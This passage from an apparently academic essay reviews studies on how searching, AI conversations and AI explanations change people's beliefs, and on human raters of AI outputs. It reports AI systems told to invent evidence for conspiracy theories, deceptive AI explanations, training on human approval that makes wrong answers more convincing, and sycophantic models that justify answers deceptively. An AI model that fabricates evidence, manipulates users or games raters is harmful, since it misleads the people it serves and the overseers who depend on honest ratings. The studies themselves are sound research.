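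Telling participants about the swap would not remove the arguments they had come up with. Suppose that our participant, while explaining her supposed opposition, had said that free help for every student might spend money on children who don't need it. That is a reasonable point, even though she thought of it under a false impression. After learning about the swap, she may consider the argument on its merits and go on opposing the policy. Strandberg and colleagues would not necessarily regret this, since they question whether opinions that no one can change are an ideal, and are encouraged that people can find support for positions they did not hold.

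I find that too generous to the swap. The participant thought of reasons against homework help because she read on a screen that she was against it, and nobody prompted her to spend the same time on reasons in favour. In the earlier illustration of thinking as retrieval, the swap changed which considerations came to mind, and disclosure doesn't bring back the ones that never did. In a fair test, researchers would tell her about the swap, show her the original answer and ask her to argue for that as well, before asking where she stood. If she still opposed the policy, I would take her endorsement seriously. Researchers could test this by giving some participants only the disclosure and others the second round of arguing as well.

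## Reflection with a search engine or an AI conversation partner

Outside the laboratory, people who want to think a claim over usually look it up or talk to someone about it. Their conclusions depend heavily on the information they find. Americans who searched online to check false news stories became more likely to believe them, mainly when the search returned unreliable sites. Short conversations with an AI system have lowered belief in conspiracy theories by about a fifth, but similar conversations raised belief by about as much when researchers told the AI to argue for the theories.

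### Searching for a false story

If her friend hands back her phone after the ten minutes, the voter may look the headline up, as social media companies, civil society groups and government agencies advise. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) tested this advice in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, which reports five experiments run between late 2019 and late 2021. Each day they took the most popular new article from each of five groups of news sites, some mainstream and some low-quality. In four of the experiments, people judged the articles within three days of publication, before most fact-checking organisations would have covered them. Six professional fact-checkers rated the same articles, and the researchers treated their most common verdict as the correct answer.

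Participants could call an article true, call it false or misleading, or say they could not tell. The table shows how the share who answered "true" changed when the researchers encouraged people to search or, in the fifth study, required them to.

| Study | Comparison | False or misleading articles | True articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searchers and non-searchers | +5.7 points | +7.2 points |
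| 2 | Same people before and after searching | +7.1 | +2.1 (not significant) |
| 3 | As study 2, with the same articles months later | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4 | As study 2, with articles about COVID-19 | +6.7 | +3.0 (not significant) |
| 5 | Searchers and non-searchers, using Google | +10.7 | +15.0 |

In the first study, searching raised the share of people who believed a false article from about 30% to about 36%. The effects were small, and on a seven-point scale of truth the increase was significant in only three of the five studies. But searching never reduced belief in false articles. In the two studies that compared separate groups, it raised belief in true and false articles by broadly similar amounts, so it may have made people more willing to answer "true" to either. In the other three, it raised belief in false articles more, although many people already believed the true ones, which left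 less room for a rise.

The second study comes closest to the voter's situation, because its participants had already judged the article when they began to search. Of those who had wrongly called a false article true, only 5.8% changed their answer to "false or misleading". Of those who had correctly called it false, 17.6% changed to "true". The study had no group that answered twice without searching, so some of these changes may come from reconsidering alone. But in the experiments on thinking time, reconsidering lowered belief in false headlines, so it is unlikely to explain a rise in belief here.

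### What the search returned

In the fifth study, participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten Google results they saw. Aslett and colleagues called a site unreliable if NewsGuard, a service whose journalists rate news sites, scored it below 60 out of 100. Of the people who searched for information about a false article, 38% saw at least one unreliable site, compared with 15% of those who searched for information about a true one.

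Belief in false articles rose among people whose search results included at least 10% unreliable sites (d = 0.29). Among those who saw only highly rated sites, belief was about the same as among people who had not searched (d = 0.01). One possible reason reliable results did not reduce belief is that most false stories never receive a fact-check, so a reliable site may cover the subject without mentioning the claim.

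The words people typed also affected what they found. One article claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine" because of COVID lockdowns and vaccine mandates. Searches that included "engineered famine" returned an unreliable site 63% of the time, while searches that used "famine" without "engineered" never did. Reliable outlets had no reason to use the phrase, so searching for it led to what researchers call a data void, where most of the available results come from low-quality sites. More generally, 77% of searches that copied a false article's headline or web address returned an unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. People with lower digital literacy were more likely to search this way. If the voter pastes the headline about the senator into a search engine, she may find several sites that repeat the story and mistake them for independent confirmation.

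This explanation is only partly established. Aslett and colleagues randomly assigned people to search, but people's choice of search terms helped determine what they found, so those who came across unreliable sites may have differed in other ways. The correct answers are also uncertain because the fact-checkers who set them agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement). However, the results pointed the same way when the researchers kept only the articles on which a stronger majority of fact-checkers agreed.

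Searching can also help. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people rated the credibility of misleading videos before and after an internet search, and the ratings fell by about a third of a standard deviation. The study reports no comparison with people who did not search, so it is weaker evidence than the two randomized studies. But the two results are compatible if the effect of searching depends on what the search turns up.

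### An AI that argues against a conspiracy theory

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), GPT-4 Turbo gave people counterevidence that they would have to find themselves with a search engine. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. The AI summarized the theory in one sentence, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. They then exchanged three rounds of messages with the AI, which could see their evidence and had instructions to persuade them out of the theory. The conversation took 8.4 minutes on average. A control group talked to the AI about something unrelated.

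In the first study, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group (95% interval 13.8 to 19.7), and in the second by 12.3 points more (10.1 to 14.7). Each fall was about a fifth of initial belief. In the first study, 27% of people who had discussed their theory ended below the midpoint, compared with 2% of the control group, so nearly three-quarters of those who had discussed it still leaned towards believing it. Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories* reports psychologist Robbie Sutton's view that the longings that draw people to such theories remain even when belief weakens.

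The researchers contacted the first study's participants again after 10 days and after two months. Average belief had not changed detectably since the end of the conversation (a change of 0.03 points after two months, interval −2.2 to 2.3). About 14% of participants did not complete the follow-up, but if all of them had returned to their original belief, the effect would still have been 12.7 points. Corrections from an argument can therefore last, at least among people who started with a settled belief.

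These figures come from the original analysis, which contained errors. In a notice from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, the journal's publisher, Phelan reports that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a code-merging error had added spliced rows to the public data. *Science* issued an expression of concern. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the researchers say that the findings survive reanalysis. The corrected data that Costello and colleagues published in September 2026 cover 748 people in the first study and 1,346 in the second, and the accompanying abstract still reports a fall of about 20% that lasted two months. Later experiments have replicated the size of the immediate effect, but the two-month result still depends on this dataset.

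### Which ingredients matter

The conversations might have worked because people trust a machine to be neutral, because the AI was friendly, or because writing out their evidence distorts people's first rating. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested these possibilities by changing one feature of the procedure at a time. Their first study had 1,290 participants.

| Version | Average fall in belief |
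|---|---|
| Standard conversation | 10.9 points |
| AI told to inform and not to persuade | 11.6 |
| AI told to keep its answers as short as possible | 13.8 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| People warned that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Belief rated before people wrote out their evidence | 10.3 |
| Rated statement left out people's own evidence | 13.3 |
| AI told to persuade without facts or reasoned argument | 3.8 |

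Only the last change clearly weakened the effect. Without evidence, the AI relied on analogies, stories and appeals to feeling, and made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. The instruction removed several things at once, including sources and reasoned rebuttals, so "facts" here refers to all of them. The study was too small to detect differences of less than about 6 or 7 points, so the other features may matter a little.

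People did not need to argue back and forth to change their minds, although doing so may have helped a little. In a second study of 903 people, the standard exchange lowered belief in their theory by 14.6 points, a single message tailored to that theory by 11.8, and a chat about an unrelated subject by 1.4.

The test of the rating procedure bears on whether writing out the case for a conspiracy theory entrenches belief in it. In the standard version, people wrote out their evidence before rating their belief. The writing might have hardened the belief, as solitary reflection seems to have done in earlier experiments, or exposed gaps and softened it, and either would make the first rating a poor baseline. People who rated their belief before writing started at 82.5, and those who rated it afterwards started at 80.5, a difference that chance could explain (interval −1.0 to 5.0). The measured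 fall in belief was much the same in both groups. Writing therefore raised belief by no more than about a point and may have lowered it. The comparison is imperfect because the group that rated first rated a shorter sentence, and beliefs that start above 80 have limited room to rise.

Conversations with an AI reduced conspiracy beliefs whether or not people knew they were talking to a machine. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), some participants believed the AI was a human expert, and their beliefs weakened about as much as those of participants who knew it was an AI. The preprint, *AI reduces conspiracy beliefs even when presented as a human expert*, describes 955 participants, each of whom reported a conspiracy belief or another poorly supported one. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van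 de Sande and colleagues, 2026), from an independent group, concludes that chatbots reduce such beliefs despite being recognisable as AI, which suggests that the AI label, if anything, makes them less persuasive.

The method also extends to events about which little is known. For *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) recruited people who held conspiracy theories about the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump or the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The studies began soon after each event, when a search engine might well lead into a data void. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* reports that the chatbot successfully countered these theories, and that its instructions included admitting when there was too little information to reach a conclusion. A page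 of search results, by contrast, may fill the gap with whatever material exists.

### The same conversation in reverse

If evidence is what changes people's minds, an AI that invents evidence might also persuade them of a false theory. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans across four studies to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and kept only those whose confidence was between 25 and 75. An AI then argued either for or against the theory. Its instructions allowed it to invent evidence in all but the third study. The researchers' automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false.

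One participant's confidence that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after GPT-4o argued for the theory with fabricated evidence. The average changes were smaller, and the table gives them in points on the 0–100 scale.

| AI system | AI argued for the theory | AI argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
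| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

In the first two rows, the AI moved people by about the same amount whichever side it took. The studies had no control group that talked about something else, but such groups barely moved in the earlier experiments, so most of the change probably came from the conversations. Arguing for the truth did produce more large changes in the first study, where 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

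Participants' impressions of the AI did not help them recognize when it was misleading. They rated the AI that argued for the theory as better informed, more collaborative, and stronger in its arguments than the one that argued against it, and they rated the two as about equally unbiased. Trust in AI also rose more after the misleading conversations than after the accurate ones.

Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate claims made it roughly two-thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories and no less effective at debunking them. Part of the reduction came from conversations in which it argued against the theory it was supposed to promote. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory even without the instruction, and belief fell by 14 points among people for whom it was supposed to promote the theory. But when standard GPT-4o promoted a theory, belief still rose by 11.5 points in the quarter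 of conversations that scored highest for factual accuracy. An AI can mislead with true statements by choosing suggestive ones and leaving out their context, as the surgeon does by mentioning only the 90% survival rate.

People were more careful about what they would say in public. In the fourth study they wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation. Arguments against a theory cut the share who would post in its favour by 24 percentage points. Arguments for it raised that share by at most about 9 points, which was not a significant change, even with systems that had raised private belief by 20 points. Costello and colleagues suggest that people may fear that sharing something false would damage their reputation. Another possibility is that some of the new belief was tentative, though the study did not test this.

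### Correction afterwards

For ethical reasons, the researchers could not let participants leave with the false belief. After the AI had argued for a theory, they warned participants that it might have used fabricated information, then had a second AI rebut each false claim in the transcript. In the first study, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. In the second, it ended 3.2 points below. The participant who had reached 99% belief in the theory about chemicals from aircraft finished at 10%.

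The choice blindness experiments left open what happens when people learn that an outside influence produced their judgment. Encouragingly, people here learned it within minutes and gave the judgment up. But the procedure combined disclosure with a detailed rebuttal, so we can't tell whether disclosure alone would have been enough. People might also simply follow whichever AI spoke last. In the fourth study, however, people who had heard the case against their theory also went through the corrective conversation, and their belief stayed lower, which counts against that explanation.

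The correction was easier than most real ones. The correcting AI had the full transcript and the instructions of the AI that had misled the participant. The voter's friend has neither, and may meet her days later, after she has repeated the story to others. Because every participant was corrected immediately, the study can't show how long a belief promoted by an AI would last without correction. The two-month evidence covers only conversations that lowered belief.

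### Analytic thinking, conviction and trust

Reflective people might gain more from good evidence and lose less from bad, though support for the first claim is modest. About 12 days after the first 2024 experiment, participants filled in a questionnaire on actively open-minded thinking. In Roozenbeek and colleagues' study, this trait predicted skill with headlines better than the Cognitive Reflection Test did. *Just the Facts* reports that the conversation's effect was 3.7 points larger for each standard deviation of open-mindedness, and still 12.2 points among people one standard deviation below average. This comparison was not planned, and its Bayes factor of 1.09 means that the data are about as likely without a link as with one. Changing their minds may also have led people to describe themselves as more open-minded, although the treatment and control groups gave similar answers.

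There is almost no evidence on how reflection affects conversations that promote a theory. The characteristics that Costello and colleagues report do not include a measure of analytic thinking. The closest is education, and more educated people changed their beliefs slightly less when conversations for and against a theory were pooled (1.6 points per standard deviation, P = 0.042). The most important question for manipulation, whether reflective people resist a fluent and dishonest AI any better than others, therefore remains open.

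Conviction made less difference than theories of motivated reasoning would suggest. In the 2024 experiments, people who called their theory extremely important to their worldview still moved by 5.8 points relative to the control group, although the interval runs from 0.3 to 11.4. In the second study of *Just the Facts*, belief fell by 9.8 points among people to whom the theory was very important and by 14.7 among the rest, a difference that was not statistically significant. Stronger initial belief did not reliably predict a weaker effect. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues found that the method also works on theories with deep ties to religion and ethnicity, where people should be strongly inclined to protect their identity. The experiments on promoting theories included only people who started out unsure, so nobody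 has tested whether an AI could convert a firm sceptic or make a believer's view more extreme.

Trust in AI was the most consistent predictor of how far people's beliefs moved. In *Just the Facts*, each extra point of trust on a seven-point scale added about 2 points to the fall in belief. In experiments where the AI argued for either side, people who trusted AI more moved further in both directions. Frequent users of AI were harder to move. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, people led to see a chatbot as politically biased found it less persuasive. General distrust is a crude defence, though, because it weakens good corrections along with bad influence.

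### When someone else chooses the evidence

These experiments changed what people read but did not systematically change how long or how hard they thought, so they can't show whether deliberation helps or harms when someone else supplies the evidence. They do show that a few minutes of engagement with a claim can help or harm judgment, depending on the source of the evidence.

In the earlier illustration of thinking as retrieval, q was the probability that the next consideration supports the claim. A search engine or an AI partner can largely set q. In the conversations about uncertain theories, people wrote about 120 words on average, while the AI wrote between 820 and 2,580. In the first of these studies, the AI made about 13 checkable claims per conversation. If the average ratings are treated as probabilities, those claims raised the odds of the theory by a factor of about 1.8, from 55:45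 to roughly 69:31. People evidently gave each claim little weight, but nearly all of the claims supported the theory. The chatbot in Li and colleagues' study only asked questions, so people had to supply their own considerations.

The results also suggest that an accurate correction can be manipulative. An AI that is allowed to invent evidence, and that moves uncertain people about 12 points in either direction, fits the definition of a manipulative influence even when it argues for the truth. The same AI with instructions to be accurate fits it less well, because it moved people 11 points towards the truth and under 5 away from it. The two versions differ in how they select evidence, which a person in the conversation can't observe.

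Reflective endorsement requires relevant information, and the voter would reasonably believe she had it after reading three websites or questioning a knowledgeable AI. But if the sites had copied one another, or the AI had been told to argue for one side, her endorsement would mostly reflect the evidence they selected. She can reduce this risk by searching in her own words instead of the headline's, and by asking for the strongest evidence both for and against the story. The first suggestion follows from Aslett and colleagues' data on search terms, though they did not assign anyone to try it, and none of these studies tested the second directly.

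## People who judge AI outputs

Companies train and check language models partly through human ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose the better of a model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers like those. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* that this method relies on people detecting a model's errors, which becomes harder as models come to know more than their raters. When a wrong answer wins a rater's approval, training rewards whatever persuaded her, so her approval is a manipulated judgment even if nobody intended to manipulate her. Wen and colleagues (2024) found that training on human approval can make a model's wrong answers more convincing.

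If thinking longer reliably helped raters spot manipulative answers, developers could solve much of the problem by paying them to slow down. Few experiments test this directly. Most recent experiments that vary time or reflection study people who take an AI's advice on a task, such as matching faces, rather than people who rate a chatbot's answers for training.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

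People often accept AI advice when they would have done better alone. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested cognitive forcing as a way to prevent this. Cognitive forcing makes people think when they make a decision, and its medical versions include checklists and diagnostic time-outs. On Mechanical Turk, 199 people looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI suggested answers with reasons, but on a quarter of the questions it missed the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and picked another.

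In some versions of the task, the advice appeared immediately. In the forcing versions, people had to answer the question themselves, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before they saw the advice. The table shows how well people found the right ingredient.

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Advice with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
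| Followed the AI's wrong choice | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Wrong advice lowered people's accuracy by 41 percentage points, and forcing reversed a little under half of that drop. The three kinds of forcing did not differ significantly, so the results did not show that answering first was better than waiting 30 seconds.

Forcing did not improve accuracy over the whole task, which suggests it also made people reject good advice. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) makes the same criticism. Judging by the published averages, when the AI was right, people found the right ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw the advice at once and 67% if they faced an obstacle. On these rough figures, forcing improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about one time in five.

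Forcing also did more for people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of people high in this trait who got both the ingredient and its replacement right from 2% to 11%. The rise among the rest, from 3% to 6%, could be chance. Participants also gave the worst ratings to the designs that protected them best, so raters who could choose their own interface might well choose one that protects them less.

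Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations in psychiatric decisions about violence risk, particularly among people low in need for cognition. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work suggesting that forcing can make people more inclined to accept a machine's output uncritically.

The content of the prompt may matter more than the interruption. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compared prompts for people writing with an AI's help. Overreliance was lowest with a prompt about the assumptions in the AI's plan and highest with one containing "what if" questions.

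People who have committed to an answer may also cling to it. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, some participants saw the AI's verdict only when it contradicted their own. They kept their answer 84% of the time when they had been right and the AI was wrong, and 41% of the time when they had been wrong and the AI was right. They could evidently tell good advice from bad to some extent, but they were not significantly more or less accurate overall than people who saw the advice in the ordinary way.

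### Wrong advice that comes with reasons

Chatbots usually give reasons for their answers. These reasons give a rater something to think about, but they may be false. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues had 1,192 Americans rate 20 statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). Half judged news headlines and half judged trivia. After each rating, an AI told them the statement was true or false, and they could revise their answer. About half of the AI's verdicts were deceptive. Some participants saw only the verdict, while others also saw an explanation written by GPT-3, an early language model.

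One false headline claimed that Planned Parenthood, an American provider of abortions and other health care, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". A deceptive explanation called the headline true and described a nationwide bus tour with a stop in Raleigh. A bare verdict of "true" raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and adding a deceptive explanation raised it by another 0.32. Deceptive explanations also lowered belief in true headlines more than a bare verdict of "false" did.

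In an unplanned comparison, Danry and colleagues found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. This doesn't necessarily mean that lies are more persuasive than the truth, because someone who already doubts a false headline can change her rating only a little when the AI agrees with her, but a lot when it disagrees.

Reflective people are better at spotting false headlines when they judge alone, but Danry and colleagues found no significant evidence that a high CRT score protected people from the AI's deception. For false headlines, the estimated effects of CRT score on people's response to deception were −0.09 and 0.13 points per standard deviation. The test had only three items, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Danry and colleagues suggest that people may defer to a system presented as a fact-checker, or that unfamiliar facts may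 overwhelm their usual checks. If so, a company could not make its ratings reliable just by hiring people who score well on tests like the CRT.

The quality of the argument made more of a difference. Danry and colleagues call an explanation logically valid if the verdict would have to be true whenever the explanation was. People believed false headlines 0.35 points less when the explanation was invalid than when it was valid (P = 0.02). One headline claimed that the television channel Newsmax planned to expand to profit from support for Donald Trump. The AI gave the invalid explanation that Newsmax had backed Trump and hired his former campaign manager. Both claims could be true without Newsmax planning to expand. A rater can catch this without knowing anything about Newsmax, by asking whether the conclusion would follow if every stated reason were true. However, an explanation that invents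 the right facts would pass this check.

Expertise offers limited protection against wrong AI suggestions. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and members of the public made decisions about teaching, sometimes with an AI's suggestions. When the AI gave a wrong suggestion without an explanation, 66% of the tutors' answers were wrong too, compared with 76% of the public's. When the AI explained its reasoning in text, the two groups no longer differed significantly.

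Persuasive explanations can take up more of people's time without improving their judgment. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared AI predictions shown alone with predictions explained by a language model. The explanations made people rely more on the AI, largely on questions it got wrong, and hardly changed their accuracy. People took longest to answer when the explanation was most persuasive, even though timing began only once the full text was on the screen. Taking longer does not necessarily mean being more sceptical, though response times varied widely and some of the extra time may have been spent rereading.

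### One adviser or two

A rater who hears from only one AI depends on the evidence that AI selects. To address this, AI safety researchers have proposed debate, where two AIs argue opposite sides and a person decides which is right. They hope that exposing a falsehood will be easier than defending it. Rahman and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on reading comprehension in which people without the relevant knowledge reached up to 88% accuracy after watching debates.

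Controversial subjects are a harder test because people start with opinions. Rahman and colleagues chose 121 claims about COVID-19 that they could check against scientific papers. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views on the pandemic and 34 with sceptical views. A person's general view could mislead them about a particular claim. For example, someone who believes that masks work might wrongly reject the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer viral particles than surgical ones.

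Participants gave an answer and a confidence rating, then went through three rounds with GPT-4o before answering again. In the debate condition, one copy of the model argued that the claim was true and another that it was false. In the comparison condition, a single adviser argued for one side, which was correct about half the time. Participants could question the AI in both conditions, and sessions averaged about 11 minutes. The table shows the share of correct answers before and after the AI rounds.

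| Participants | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
| Mainstream views | 63.4% → 55.9% | 64.2% → 71.1% |
| Sceptical views | 59.3% → 64.3% | 62.0% → 69.0% |

Participants did somewhat better than chance on their own, and 11 minutes with a single adviser did not improve their accuracy. When the adviser argued against a participant's first answer, it changed her mind 75% of the time if it was right and 51% of the time if it was wrong, so people could tell good arguments from bad ones to some degree. But their first answers were right more often than not, so an adviser who disagreed with them was usually wrong (in 140 of 223 sessions). When the adviser supported a wrong first answer, 81% of participants kept it.

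Debate mainly stopped people from abandoning correct answers. Participants with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of sessions with one adviser. Debate was not detectably better at correcting people who started out wrong. Of participants who were at least 70% confident in a wrong answer, 33% corrected it after a debate and 42% after hearing from one adviser, a difference that could be chance. Hearing both sides might have kept the voter from believing the story about the senator, but now that she believes it, this experiment gives little reason to expect a debate to correct her more reliably than an honest adviser would.

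Prior views did not have the effect that identity protection predicts. Sceptics and people with mainstream views both improved by seven points after debates. After sessions with one adviser, sceptics also improved, while the mainstream group got worse. The groups therefore differed in how much more debate helped than a single adviser, but this difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.13).

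All 896 sessions came from 68 people, so the estimates are less certain than if each session had involved a different person. Nobody spent the 11 minutes thinking alone, so the experiment can't show what debate adds to solitary reflection. It does show that whether a long session helps raters can depend on the information and arguments they have to work with. The experiments with AI and conspiracy theories suggest the same.

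### Looking and thinking for longer

*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) reports one of the few recent experiments to control time directly. In it, 129 people judged whether two photographs, which disappeared after two, five or ten seconds, showed the same person. Participants answered, saw a simulated facial recognition system's answer, and then answered again. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time.

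The system's advice improved accuracy most when people had only two seconds to look. It is sensible to rely more on a good adviser when one has seen less. People who had less time did not accept significantly more of the system's mistakes, but the system made only two mistakes in each block of 26 pairs, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference. At every viewing time, people with the system's help did worse on average than the system would have done alone. Like the experiment with disappearing news stories, this one limited how long people could look, not how long they could think.

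More time can also let people's own opinions carry more weight. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later the experts repeated the task with an AI's suggestions. In both sessions, they worked against a timer on half of the images.

The experts followed the AI more closely when its estimate resembled their own earlier mistake. The timer made them rely on the AI more in general but seemed to weaken this bias, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Without the timer, the experts may have checked the AI's estimate against their own impression of the image, which cannot catch an error they share with the AI. The sample was very small, so this is a lead for further research.

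The results are no clearer when people choose to spend longer. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), people who stood to lose money spent 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the AI's advice, but they used the advice less well than people under ordinary conditions. People under time pressure also used it less well. The prospect of a loss may have made people anxious as well as slower. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who took longer over a decision rejected more of the AI's advice, both right and wrong, but they may have taken longer because they already doubted it.

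In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), financial stakes made participants who had AI advice more likely to answer correctly and more likely to admit that they did not know. A rater who must say which of two answers is better can't admit not knowing unless the interface offers that option.

Experiments on vision compare much shorter times. Researchers can alter an image slightly so that a computer vision system misclassifies it, for example by adding a faint pattern that makes the system label a dog as a cat. In 2018 Elsayed and colleagues showed people such images for less than a tenth of a second, and the alterations pushed their answers towards the wrong category. Veerabadran and colleagues reported in 2023 that even fainter alterations influenced people who could look for as long as they liked. When people had to say which of two almost identical pictures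 looked more like a cat, for instance, they chose the one altered towards that category more often than chance.

These experiments used different alterations and asked different questions, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of viewing time. People in the 2023 experiment were choosing between two pictures with no obvious difference, not mistaking one object for another, and the alteration influenced their choice. A rater who sees two answers that look equally good is in a similar position, and she may not find out what influenced her choice however long she looks.

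### Answers that show their reasoning

Signs that somebody has thought hard may also influence raters. In *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition*, De Neys and Raoelison (2025) asked people to rate the reasoning of individuals described in a few sentences. Some individuals followed their intuition and spent little effort, while others reflected deeply and took a long time. The descriptions also gave their past accuracy as high or low, or left it out.

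Participants consistently rated deliberators higher than intuitive thinkers, even when both had the same accuracy. The preference remained in one study that explicitly gave both the same score, such as 95%. When participants in another study could bet on who would solve a problem, 77% chose the highly accurate deliberator and 22% the highly accurate intuitive thinker. Both were equally likely to be right, so choosing the deliberator didn't lower participants' chances of winning, but it shows how strongly people associate deliberation with reliability.

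Thinking longer did not weaken the preference for the deliberator in the last study, which used a two-response design. When the description did not mention accuracy, the deliberator led by 1.89 points on a 0-to-10 scale in the hurried ratings and by 2.80 points in the unhurried ones. Preferring the deliberator is reasonable in that case, because effort is some evidence of accuracy. But an AI can very easily produce text that looks like the result of effort, and De Neys and Raoelison warn that others could exploit the preference.

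Many AI systems now write out their reasoning before or alongside an answer. If the preference extends to these systems, a rater may favour an answer with visible reasoning over one without it that is just as likely to be right, and training on those ratings would reward the appearance of reasoning. This is an extrapolation, since De Neys and Raoelison's participants read about human thinkers and never saw their reasoning.

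Visible steps can also help a rater find a mistake. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem. A rater can find errors in a worked calculation if each line is easy to verify, but is more likely to take a long argument that needs an hour to check as a sign that the AI was careful.

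The reasoning steps may also be misleading. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) examined sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear. Reasoning generally made the models' final answers less sycophantic. In some cases, however, the models still gave the answer the user wanted and justified it deceptively, with calculation errors, logical inconsistencies or one-sided arguments. A rater who trusts an answer because it includes reasoning might approve these answers without checking them.

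Developers can use AI models instead of people as raters, but that may not remove the bias. De Neys and Raoelison gave the same descriptions to two older models, ChatGPT 3.5 and 4, and both preferred the deliberators, as people did.
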